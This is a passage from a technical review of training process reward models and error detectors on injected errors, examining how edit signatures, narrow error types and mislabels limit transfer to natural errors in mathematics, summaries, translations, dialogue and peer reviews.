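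Li and colleagues checked 50 injected steps of each type by hand and judged between 88% (context inconsistencies) and 100% (fabrications) successful. But some of the successful examples they publish make poor training negatives. One problem asks for the distance between the centres of a triangle's inscribed and circumscribed circles. The injected "instruction inconsistency" correctly calculates the triangle's area as 30, which the correct solution needs three steps later. Training a PRM to reject this step would teach it to reject correct mathematics. The published fabrication has the opposite problem, because people can suspect it is false without knowing any mathematics. It introduces a "Chrono Vector", supposedly discovered by a Dr. Sophia Patel, that adds a factor for time to the cross product formula.

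Li and colleagues generated 12,000 examples each for GSM8K and MATH, balanced across the types, and trained six PRMs, one per type. To score a solution, they sum the logarithms of all six models' scores over all steps. The table shows the accuracy after selection from 64 solutions generated by Llama-3-70B. Each trained verifier uses Llama-3-8B as its base model.

| Verifier | Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
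|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | none | 88% | 48% |
| One PRM | human step labels | 90% | 53% |
| One PRM | natural solutions with rollout labels | 91% | 53% |
| One PRM | injected errors, labelled only right or wrong | 90% | 54% |
| Six PRMs | injected errors, one type each | 93% | 58% |

A single PRM trained on injected errors did about as well as one trained on natural solutions. The improvement appeared only when six separate models each looked for one type of error. Li and colleagues credit the finer labels, but a single model trained to name the error type, built on a smaller base model, reached only 90% and 54%. They attribute this to imbalanced data, in which "no error" is by far the most common label. Combining six models may itself improve the ranking, so a fair control would combine six PRMs trained on plain right-or-wrong labels. Li and colleagues also sampled only 100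 test problems from each dataset, and if they measured accuracy on those, a difference of 4 points on MATH is four problems.

They also removed the six PRMs one at a time. Removing the one for calculation errors lowered scores the most, by 4 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH. Removing the one for fabrications lowered scores by 2 points on each, which is surprising for an error so rare in arithmetic. This would fit the idea that the number of models matters as well as the types of error they cover.

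### Wrong steps with correct arithmetic

A calculator can catch 12 × 8 = 86, so a PRM that runs alongside one doesn't need to. It would be more useful for the PRM to catch a line like 96 − 8 = 88, which subtracts the number of pens in one box instead of the number of faulty pens. The arithmetic is right, so you can tell the step is wrong only if you've read the problem.

Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, generate errors of this kind for quantitative science problems. They express each step as an operation on named quantities with units, so that a program can check its form, its arithmetic and its units. GPT-5.2 then proposes one of two changes to a correct step:

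- another valid formula from the same field;
- another quantity with the same unit, such as the initial velocity in place of the final one.

An algebraic solver recomputes the result of the altered step, so the step passes all the program's checks. This carries the error through to the step's result, before any later steps are considered.

Zi and colleagues made 140,000 such negatives and paired them with 140,000 correct steps. They trained the PRM on each pair with the loss

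max(0, 0.5 − (R(s⁺) − R(s⁻))),

where R is the PRM's score between 0 and 1, s⁺ the correct step and s⁻ the altered one. The loss falls to zero once the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher, and the pair then has no further effect. When the system solves a problem, the program first throws out candidate steps that fail its checks, and the PRM ranks the remainder.

The solver guarantees that the altered step is consistent, but not that it is wrong. Many physics problems can be solved in several ways, and a different formula from the same field may be the start of another valid solution. The label "wrong" therefore depends on GPT-5.2's judgment. This method has no equivalent of Chi and Wang's derivability check because the relevant rules of physics and the facts of each problem are only partly formalised.

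### Altering the answer instead of a step

A developer can also leave every step as the model wrote it and use injected errors only to calculate the labels. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* does this with wrong final answers. Its method scores a step by how far the step moves a language model towards the correct answer A and away from wrong answers W:

r(s) = [log p(A | q, s) − log p(A | q)] − mean over W of [log p(W | q, s) − log p(W | q)].

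Here q is the problem, s is the step, and p is the probability that the language model assigns to an answer. Suppose that before any step, the model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the answer 81 working pens and 0.10 to the answer 71. If the line 12 × 8 = 96 changes these to 0.60 and 0.05, its score is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39. If the line 12 × 8 = 86 changes them to 0.15 and 0.40, its score is log 0.5 − log 4, or about −2.08. The PRM trains on these scores after a formula maps them to the range from 0 to 1.

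The method prompts the language model for four wrong answers per problem. The model is told to reuse the result of a faulty intermediate step where it can, or else to shift the correct answer by 1, 2 or 10%. When the model makes no mistakes, light edits supply the wrong answers instead. For example, swapping the operator in the second line of the pen solution gives 96 + 15 = 111, and flipping the sign of the result gives −81. These edits never appear in the solutions given to the PRM, because its training steps come from 80,000 solutions in an existing collection of model-written mathematics. A clumsy edit can therefore distort a label but can't leave traces in the text.

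A PRM trained on these labels averaged an F1 of 34.6 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.7 for one trained on rollout labels for the same solutions, and labelling took 16% as long. With only the correct answer in the formula, the F1 fell to 15.5, because a step can raise the probability of the right answer without being sound. The full formula scored 39.5 in that comparison, which doesn't match the 34.6 in the main results, but the drop is large from either figure. Using one, two or four wrong answers changed the F1 by only a few points. These comparisons don't vary where the wrong answers came from, so they don't show how much the light edits contribute.

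## What else can a model learn from such pairs, and how can one tell?

An injected error is also an edit, so a reward model can lower its training loss by detecting the error, the edit or both.

### Traces an edit can leave

The injection signature depends on the injector. These are the main candidates:

- An improbable token, such as a year that looks out of place. A reward model can learn to penalise surprising words in general, including true ones.
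- A clash with later text. An unpropagated error contradicts the lines that follow, whereas a model that makes the same slip itself usually carries it forward.
- The injector's phrasing. An injector may tidy up typos, favour certain words or even comment on the error. When Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, prompted language models to insert mistakes, the models often admitted to the mistake in the text or wrote an implausible one.
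- A changed length. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses seven kinds of flawed mathematics solutions to train a reward model. One kind, which is wordy but empty, has an average length of 235, while the other six average between 44 and 57. If the correct solutions are also short, length alone gives away the wordy kind.
- A favoured position. If an injector rarely alters the first step, perhaps because it only restates the problem, a PRM can learn to trust first steps.
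- A narrow range of error types. If an injector only changes numbers, the model may learn to check numbers and nothing else.

*Correct Is Not Enough* keeps each of its seven kinds of error between 10.9% and 15.9% of the flawed solutions, so that the reward model does not become "a detector for one synthetic artifact". This reduces the influence of traces specific to one kind, but not of those common to all seven.

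### How a signature weakens the learning of errors

Suppose a reward model lowers an answer's score for two features only. It subtracts u if the answer contains an error, and v for each unit of signature. In an injected pair, the answers differ by 1 in error and by a in signature. The preferred answer therefore scores u + av higher, and the Bradley–Terry loss is

L = −log σ(u + av).

Gradient descent with step size η changes the two weights by

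- Δu = η(1 − σ(u + av))
- Δv = ηa(1 − σ(u + av)).

At every step, v grows a times as much as u. If both start at zero, v always equals au, so the margin on injected pairs is

M = u + av = u(1 + a²), which gives u = M/(1 + a²).

A natural error has no injection signature, so the model penalises it by u alone, and the margin shrinks from M to M/(1 + a²). With a = 3 and M = 4, it falls to 0.4. If other differences between answers add normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1, the model ranks nearly 100% of injected pairs correctly but only about 66% of natural ones. The table shows other values of a with M = 4.

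| Signature difference a | Share of M due to the signature | Margin on natural errors | Natural pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.2 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 | 97.7% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.8 | 78.8% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.4 | 65.5% |

The value of a describes how strongly the model internally represents the signature compared with the error. For an unpropagated error, a could well be above 1, because the contradiction between two lines is easier to detect than the wrong calculation.

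More training would help, but slowly. Raising the margin on injected pairs to 10 would bring the margin on natural errors to 1 and the share of correct rankings to 84%. But at M = 4 the factor 1 − σ(M) has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, so each update barely changes the weights. The developer would also see no reason to continue, because the model already ranks almost every injected pair correctly.

The calculation assumes that the score is a weighted sum of two fixed features, that both weights start at zero, that a is the same in every pair, and that natural errors register as strongly as injected ones. Real reward models start from a trained language model and form new features during training. The result improves if some pairs lack the signature, because those pairs train only u, and gets worse if natural errors are subtler than injected ones. The numbers illustrate a mechanism and don't predict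 the accuracy of any particular model.

### Putting the same signature on both answers

If the preferred answer has the same signature as the dispreferred one, their difference in that feature is zero, so the weight v receives no gradient and stays at zero. All of M then comes from u, and natural errors get the full margin of 4. A developer could achieve this by having the injector rewrite both answers, making one false and keeping the other true. Even partial success would help. If the true rewrite had two of the three units of signature, a would fall to 1 and the margin on natural errors would be 2.

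*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses the same cancellation to measure what a trained reward model responds to. To measure how much the model favours positive sentiment, for example, *RATE* has GPT-4o rewrite each answer with the opposite sentiment, then rewrite the result to restore the original sentiment. It then compares the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, which are both free of typos. Comparing the first rewrite with the original answer would mix the effects of sentiment and spelling, because GPT-4o also corrects typos nearly every time.

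They tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these, with typos in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting that version to start with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the initial vowel lowers the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the expected effect of zero. Across the dataset, the estimate from single rewrites moved further from zero as the typos increased, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to zero.

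Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for injected errors. An injector probably fixes typos whether it writes a true sentence or a false one, but it may choose a likely year when asked for the true one and an unlikely year when asked for a false one. Rewriting both answers would not cancel that difference.

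### Improbability and verifiers built on the policy

A developer can build a verifier from the same model that writes the answers, as Chi and Wang did with their PRMs. The verifier then starts with a network that already computes each token's probability under the policy, so it can easily use improbability as a feature. This corresponds to a large a in the calculation above.

A model trained on such pairs can learn to treat improbable tokens as errors, which is misleading when it judges a policy's natural errors. A policy samples its answers from its own probabilities, so its errors tend to be tokens to which it assigns fairly high probability. If it always picks the most probable token, every wrong token it writes was the most probable one at that point. An injector has no such limit and can write a number that the policy would produce once in ten thousand attempts.

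Injected and natural errors differ only in degree in how improbable their tokens are. Cao and Wang's summariser gave the start of a wrong club name a probability of only 0.10. That is a surprisal (−log p) of 2.3, compared with 9.2 for a one-in-ten-thousand token. A verifier that penalises improbable tokens can therefore still catch some natural errors, mostly where the policy was unsure.

The verifier will do worst on confident mistakes, where the policy gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one. In the example with a = 3 and M = 4, the weight v is 1.2. If the wrong answer is half a unit less surprising than the right one, the margin becomes 0.4 − 1.2 × 0.5 = −0.2, and with the same noise the verifier scores the wrong answer higher 58% of the time. This is a serious weakness in best-of-N selection, because a policy is likely to repeat a confident mistake in many of its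 N answers.

Copying the wording of natural errors may not solve the problem, because a token's probability depends on its context. A model may be likely to write 12 × 8 = 86 in one solution and very unlikely to write it in another. Wu and colleagues' injector could reproduce nearly all of their models' own multiplication errors word for word, but the models trained with it still recognised injected errors more often than natural ones.

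### Errors the injector never makes

A grader can also miss natural errors because the injector produces too few kinds of error. The theory behind this comes from work on counterfactually augmented data, in which people minimally edit a text so that its correct label changes, and a classifier is trained on both versions.

Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A text mentions two children eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, and changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the sentence contradict it. A classifier can learn from this pair that only the verb matters. It may then miss the contradiction when a sentence mentions three children instead of two.

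They analyse the problem with a linear classifier and two groups of features. Robust features always have the same relation to the label, while the relation of spurious features can change between training and use. If the edits change all the robust features, each spurious feature appears equally often with both labels, and the classifier learns to ignore it. This is the main argument for injected errors, because the two answers in a pair share their topic, tone and format. But if the edits change only some of the robust features, the classifier learns to ignore the rest too, because they also appear equally often with both labels.

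Suppose the spurious signal is as strong as the robust one, and let m be the share of the robust signal that comes from the edited features. Joshi and He state that partial edits lead to a higher error than no edits if m is below about 0.77. However, under their stated assumptions, the model's error is (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)) with partial edits and 1/6 with none, so the threshold should be 0.5. With either threshold, partial edits can be worse than none.

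Injected errors usually differ from this setting in that the original answers are correct. A kind of error that the injector never makes is therefore absent from both versions, so training provides no information about it, rather than false evidence that it doesn't matter. But if a "correct" original contains an unnoticed error, that error would appear in both versions, and a detector would learn from the original to accept it. Zheng and colleagues found errors in about half of the right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems in their study.

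Joshi and He then tested the theory on real edits. They sorted people's edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was RoBERTa trained on the same number of ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on test examples of each type.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number word changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
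|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

The model trained on inserted words did well on new examples of the same type but scored 14 points below the baseline on negation. Training on replaced phrases gave more even results, perhaps because phrase replacement includes many of the other types. However, on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, replacing part of the training data with narrow, single-word edits raised accuracy on all five types of test edit.

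When Joshi and He added more types of edit but kept the total at 1,400 examples, accuracy rose on a dataset from different sources. Adding more data of the same kind was less useful, and above about 2,000 examples, ordinary data gave better results than edited data. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that edited data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data and could make models less robust on challenge examples.

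Edits written by people also contain patterns that a model can learn. In the ordinary inference data, sentences with a word such as "not" were already mostly contradictions, and the edits strengthened this pattern. Joshi and He tested models on sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions. Models trained on the edits were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

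One response is to allow freer edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generates edits that change more than the minimum and uses them to train sentiment classifiers. Training on these edits gave better results than training on other automatic edits in nearly every test, and on most datasets from other sources it also beat training on minimal edits written by people. For injected errors, a freer rewrite can include more kinds of error, but it also lets the injector change the length and phrasing more.

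### Testing for edits

The most direct test for a signature is to train a separate classifier to tell edited answers from originals. If it fails, a signature may still exist, because the classifier may be too weak to detect it. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a simple classifier separated human texts from AI-edited ones with 69.8% accuracy, while the best version of EditLens, a specialised detector, reached 93.1%. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word, and also sorts whole texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with an average F1 of 0.916 over the three classes. Both works study AI editing in general, which probably leaves more traces than one altered number.

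A classifier's success can also be ambiguous. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that small models struggled to tell whether someone had tampered with a program but that larger ones did steadily better. The larger models may have recognised traces of tampering or found more of the bugs. A developer can separate these explanations by training the classifier on originals and control edits, which the same injector makes while leaving the answer correct. The classifier then has no errors to find, so if it succeeds, the edits contain a trace, although the reward model may not be using it.

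### Control edits as a test of the grader

Control edits can also test the reward model directly. In the sentence about Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize, an injector could replace "in 1911" with "three years before the First World War began". The statement stays true, but the wording is less expected. If the score drops almost as much as it does for the false year 1921, the model is mainly penalising unexpected wording. In the example with a = 3 and M = 4, a control edit with the full signature lowers the score by 3.6 points, and an injected error lowers it by 4.

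The control edit must have the feature that the model is suspected of relying on. For instance, a smooth paraphrase can't show whether a model penalizes improbable words. To test for reliance on position, *EST-PRM* (2026) reorders the steps of a solution while keeping every step after those it depends on. The solution stays correct, so a PRM that judged only the logic would give it much the same score. Different PRMs had different main weaknesses, so testing only one kind of change can miss a particular model's weakness.

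Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, apply such edits during training. Fixed rules change the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer but keep its content. If m is the original margin over the dispreferred answer and m′ the margin after an edit, they calculate the sensitivity of a pair as

s = mean of |m − m′| + μ × (share of edits with m′ < 0),

where μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. They then multiply the pair's loss by 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger, so that sensitive pairs have less influence. On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3% to 50.0%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter one from 49.8% to 54.4%.

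Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary preference pairs, so their gains don't show how much reweighting would help with injected errors. When they calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, the smaller model scored 38.5%, which is worse than with no reweighting. Control edits should therefore test the trained grader, not the model it started from.

### New injectors and unseen error types

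A developer can also test a grader on errors from an injector not used in training. A large drop in score suggests that the grader relied on traces of the old injector, provided the new errors are no harder. A stable score is weaker evidence that it did not, because injectors that follow similar instructions may leave similar traces. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average when other language models wrote the errors, but those models followed the same procedure and list of error types.

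Leaving an error type out of training, as Joshi and He did, tests whether a grader has learned anything beyond the types in its training data. A grader that detects the unseen type may have learned either a general skill or a trace that the injector leaves on every type. Testing it on an unseen type from an unseen injector is therefore more informative.

### Natural errors of equal difficulty

In use, a grader has to find natural errors, but a lower score on these than on injected ones proves little by itself, because natural errors may simply be harder to find. *HalluGen* (2025) gives an example from image restoration, in which a program reconstructs a picture from an imperfect measurement. The paper reports results for a detector trained only on injected false details, measured by AUC, the probability that the detector ranks a random faulty image above a random sound one.

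| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Injected details that conflict with the measurement | 0.91 |
| Injected details that are consistent with it | 0.77 |
| Real output of restoration programs | 0.73 |

The detector scores 0.18 lower on real errors than on the easier injected ones, but only 0.04 lower than on the harder injected ones. The apparent size of the drop therefore depends heavily on which injected errors are used for comparison.

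How hard an answer is to verify depends on both the problem and the model that wrote the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, describes a verifier that works without reference answers. Its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a test took its natural errors from a strong model and its injected errors from easy problems, the verifier could do much worse on the natural errors even if the injected ones had no signature.

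The bias can also go in the opposite direction. McAleese and colleagues note that people found the inserted bugs in their data harder to spot than the natural ones, which a human reviewer had already caught once.

Wrong labels can produce a similar drop. Suppose a verifier catches 90% of real errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct steps. If 20% of the steps labeled as errors in a natural test set are correct, it will flag 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73% of them. The measured detection rate falls by 17 points, although the verifier is just as good at finding real errors.

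A fairer test would compare natural and injected errors of the same kind from the same problems, with human-checked labels for both. The developer could then match the errors for difficulty, measured by how often a grader not trained on injected errors finds them. Xu and Gao's study contains a rough version of this comparison. Their word-based classifier did much worse on natural failures than on injected ones, but GPT-4.1 did slightly better, so general difficulty is unlikely to explain the classifier's drop.

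One can also train another grader on natural errors and test both graders on the injected and natural sets. If both do worse on the natural set, that set is probably harder or has worse labels. If only the grader trained on injected errors does worse there, the likely cause is its training data. It may have learned a signature, or it may never have seen the relevant kinds of error. Control edits can help distinguish the two, because only a grader that has learned a signature should mark them down.

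## Do detectors trained on injected factual errors find natural ones?

Detectors trained on injected factual errors find many natural errors in some settings and almost none in others. The clearest failure comes from a 2021 study of news summaries that tested the same detectors on both injected and natural errors, though its summarisers and detectors were tiny by current standards.

### Errors of the wrong kind

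In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) sorted the errors of real summarisers into four groups: errors in names, numbers or dates; errors in events; errors in other noun phrases; and garbled or ungrammatical text. They divided the first three groups into intrinsic errors, which muddle information from the article, and extrinsic errors, which add new information. "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic error because it merges a lawyer called Paul with the phone company Telstra. A press conference that the article never mentions is an extrinsic error.

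On XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, 60% of the errors made by BART were extrinsic. Summarisers trained on CNN/Daily Mail stay closer to the article, and only 14% of their summaries contained an error. These errors were usually intrinsic and arose when the model shortened or merged sentences. For example, in one summary two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when in fact they were in hospital after a trip there.

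Goyal and Durrett compared the real summarisers' errors with two kinds of synthetic data. One used FactCC's rules for swapping names, numbers and pronouns. The other used a paraphrasing model that ranks several rewrites of a sentence. They took the tenth-best, which is more likely than the best to contain a mistake, and labelled any new information in it as wrong. Neither kind of synthetic data had the same mix of errors as the real summarisers. For instance, the rules produced intrinsic event errors almost only by swapping pronouns. The comparisons rest on small samples. When both researchers checked the same 50 summaries, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong.

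They then trained three detector designs on each kind of data. The table shows the range of accuracy across the designs, in percent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | CNN/Daily Mail, synthetic errors | CNN/Daily Mail, real summaries | XSum, synthetic errors | XSum, real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94.8–96.4 | 72.3–76.7 | 94.3–96.1 | 50.9–53.6 |
| Tenth-best paraphrases | 91.2–97.8 | 64.4–72.1 | 95.9–97.9 | 51.6–54.2 |
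| 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries | – | 55.9 (best design) | – | 65.6–78.7 |

All the detectors trained on synthetic data recognised new examples of the same kind, but on real XSum summaries they did little better than guessing. Training on 2,000 human-labelled summaries worked better than training on 40,000 or more synthetic examples. Harder test summaries alone can't explain the weak results on XSum, because the detectors trained on human labels were tested on the same summaries.

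Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure to a fundamental difference between synthetic and real errors. The labels on the correct examples may be another cause. The rules treat XSum's reference summaries as correct, but according to earlier work they cite, about 75% of these are noisy or contain unsupported content. The detector therefore learns to accept the kinds of additions that XSum summarisers make. Human labels fix both problems at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Injecting errors only into references that someone has checked would separate them.

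The best detector trained on natural errors, from human-labelled XSum summaries, scored only 55.9% on CNN/Daily Mail, well below the detectors trained on errors injected by FactCC's rules. Those rules mostly mix up details from within the article, which is closer to the mistakes CNN/Daily Mail summarisers make. On this evidence, the kind of error in the training data matters more than whether it is natural.

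It also mattered little which model had made the natural errors. For each of four XSum summarisers, Goyal and Durrett trained one detector on labelled summaries from other sources and a second on the same data plus 200 labelled summaries from that summariser. The first detector scored between 74.1% and 85.3%, and beat the second for three of the four summarisers. On-policy errors were therefore unnecessary here, although the summarisers were all trained on the same dataset and so probably made similar errors.

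During training on CNN/Daily Mail, accuracy on synthetic errors rose steadily while accuracy on real summaries fluctuated. Goyal and Durrett used human-labelled summaries to choose the best version of each detector for the real CNN/Daily Mail test. A developer with only injected errors could not have made that choice and might have ended up with a worse detector than those in the table.

### Hallucinated translations

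In machine translation, a hallucination is usually output unrelated to the source text. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) collected natural examples in 18 translation directions, partly because conclusions drawn from deliberately disturbed models or data might not carry over to natural hallucinations.

Their annotation guidelines show how far injected errors can differ from natural ones. A translated word counts as hallucinated only if the annotator can find no reasonable link between it and the source. Translating "1911" as "1921" would count as a mistranslation instead, because both are years, so a detector trained on swapped years would be trained on errors that don't meet the definition of hallucination. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), which deals with Sinhala-to-English translation, describes a more elaborate injector that corrupts a good sentence and uses BART to rebuild it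 fluently. It also reports an argument from 2023 that such errors differ fundamentally from natural hallucinations, some of which are repetitive or unrelated to the source.

Good translation models rarely hallucinate. To get enough examples, Dale and colleagues fed a small model noisy text, such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and favoured translations that existing detectors flagged as suspicious. They found that one of the most reliable signs of a hallucination was that the model that produced the translation gave it a low probability. A verifier that had learned to penalise improbable text would therefore catch many of these errors, which weakens the case against improbability as a cue, at least for hallucinations this severe. However, they also used this probability to help select the translations, which may have distorted the comparison.

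### New injectors and new kinds of error

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) report more favourable results in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*. They took 1,000 correct replies from each of three dialogue datasets and had language models write three kinds of bad reply: nonsensical ones, irrelevant ones, and ones that confuse one entity with another. For each kind, the model wrote three candidates, scored them for how hallucinated and how plausible they were, and kept the best. The prompt also included another model's description of the correct replies' style, so that the detector could not rely on differences in length or tone.

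Detectors trained on replies from one injector reached an average F1 of 0.938 on new replies from the same injector. The average was 0.846 on replies from other injectors and 0.867 on other dialogue tasks. Language models prompted to find the errors, without training, averaged 0.613. Training on the same amount of data from several injectors raised the score on unseen injectors to 0.878. Matching the style helped less, adding about 0.01 on style-matched test replies.

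These averages are hard to judge in absolute terms, because each dataset contains three hallucinated replies for every correct one. If the test sets have the same ratio and F1 is calculated with hallucinated replies as the positive class, a detector that flagged every reply would score 0.857, slightly higher than the trained detectors' 0.846 on replies from new injectors.

Xie and colleagues also left one kind of error at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on that kind. The table shows the F1 for each kind with and without it in training.

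| Dialogue dataset | Confused entity: with / without | Nonsensical reply: with / without | Irrelevant reply: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.858 / 0.451 | 0.932 / 0.932 | 0.947 / 0.931 |
| ReDial | 0.849 / 0.719 | 0.969 / 0.965 | 0.975 / 0.951 |
| SalesBot | 0.932 / 0.751 | 0.978 / 0.975 | 0.987 / 0.977 |

The detectors needed little training on nonsensical or irrelevant replies, which a reader can spot without checking any facts. The score dropped sharply on confused entities, the closest of the three error types to an ordinary factual error. Training on several injectors made the drop smaller, with a score on OpenDialKG of 0.762 instead of 0.451.

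All of these tests use injected errors, and the injectors used the same instructions and list of error types, so their errors may carry the same traces. Xie and colleagues caution that their scores may not match performance in production, which has other kinds of error and different rates of the familiar ones.

### Real mistakes in peer reviews

*HalluPeer*, the peer-review dataset, includes a test on real errors. Lin and colleagues collected 38,063 reviews of papers submitted to two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and had the language model Qwen3-32B falsify individual sentences. They counted any claim that the submitted paper contradicts or does not support as an error. The model followed 205 detailed error types, such as replacing the year of a citation, and a filter removed rewrites that kept the original meaning.

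Lin and colleagues argue from the detector's stable scores on new injectors that it does not merely exploit superficial traces, but their test on real reviews is more informative. Two experts read 1,161 NeurIPS reviews without seeing any detector's output and found factual errors in 20. Lin and colleagues then ran several detectors on the same reviews. The trained detectors were trained only on injected errors in ICLR reviews.

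| Detector | Flawed reviews found (of 20) | Sound reviews flagged (of 1,141) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on injected errors | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 19 | 337 | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on injected errors | 16 | 264 | 5.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 14 | 388 | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 20 | 376 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | 17 | 3 | 85.0% |

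The trained Qwen3-32B found every flawed review, at a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Since flawed reviews are so rare, even this rate produces about 13 false alarms for every hit. If π is the share of flawed reviews, t the share of these that the detector finds and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If 1.7% of the real reviews are flawed (π) and the detector flags all of those (t = 100%) along with 22.1% of the sound ones (f), 7.4% of its flags are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of flawed and sound reviews, 82% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags on the real reviews to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

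Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first screen, which narrows 1,161 reviews to 272 for a person or stronger model to check. In a separate case study, they inspected 200 flagged passages from a larger set of reviews and confirmed only 11 errors. Some false alarms came from reviewers who had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper under review.

Before training on injected errors, Qwen3-32B already found 19 of the 20 flawed reviews and GPT-OSS-120B found all 20, so training could add little to detection on this set. The one additional review that Qwen3-32B found after training could be chance, and with only 20 cases, a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%. Training had a clearer benefit in reducing Qwen3-32B's false alarms by a quarter. Without training on injected errors, Claude Opus 4.7 missed three flawed reviews but raised only three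 false alarms.

Training helped much more on injected errors than on real ones. The next table compares Qwen3-32B's results on both kinds of error in NeurIPS reviews. The false-positive rates for the injected test are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates, which imply equal numbers of edited and unedited reviews.

| Qwen3-32B | Injected errors found | Unedited reviews flagged | Real errors found | Sound real reviews flagged |
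|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61% | about 35% | 95% | 29.5% |
| Trained on injected errors | 85% | about 13% | 100% | 22.1% |

On the injected test, training raised the detection rate by 24 points and lowered the false-positive rate by about 22. On real reviews, the changes were 5 and 7 points, though only the false-positive rate had much room to improve. The detector may have learned to recognize traces of the injection process, which doesn't help on real reviews, or it may have learned to find error types that real reviewers seldom make. The comparison is also rough, because Lin and colleagues injected errors only into reviews that agreed with the final assessment of the paper, and these may be cleaner than average.

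A signature left by editing can't explain the detections in real reviews, since nobody had edited those reviews. But human reviewers, rather than language models, made the mistakes in that test. One reviewer, for example, wrote that a paper used the model phi-3 when it used Phi-2. The result is good evidence of transfer from injected errors to human ones, but a detector for model-written reviews would need its own test.

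### Comparing natural and synthetic benchmarks

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a meta-study of hallucination detection, sort benchmarks by how the errors arose:

- **Natural** benchmarks collect what models write in ordinary use of the task, and people or programs label the errors afterwards.
- **Semi-natural** benchmarks also contain genuine model errors, but their makers choose conditions that provoke them. PsiloQA, for instance, withholds the text that a model needs to answer a question.
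- **Synthetic** benchmarks contain errors or misleading evidence that their makers constructed.

By this division, the real summaries in Goyal and Durrett's tests are natural. HalOmi is closer to semi-natural, because its makers used noisy input and favoured suspicious output. Xie and colleagues' test sets are entirely synthetic. The 1,161 peer reviews fit none of the groups because people wrote them.

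Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to natural errors, because the way a benchmark is built can leave artifacts. They treat every score as a property of the detector and the benchmark together. However, they don't measure how scores or rankings change between the three groups. Their only experiment compares ways of scoring a detector that highlights the wrong words.

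Scores on natural errors may also be lower because people disagree about where a natural error begins and ends, whereas an injected error has exact boundaries. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model outputs in which several annotators had marked the hallucinated words, and compared each annotator with the majority of the others. The average F1 was 0.288 when the boundaries had to match exactly and 0.653 when overlapping characters counted. On injected errors, Lin and colleagues' trained detector reached 0.86 with exact boundaries. No detector could be expected to match that score on natural errors if people agree so little about the boundaries.

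*HAD* (2025), which trains detectors mainly on synthetic hallucinations, assumes a single faulty passage per text but acknowledges that real outputs often contain several errors, sometimes of different types. It suggests splitting the output into smaller units before checking it.

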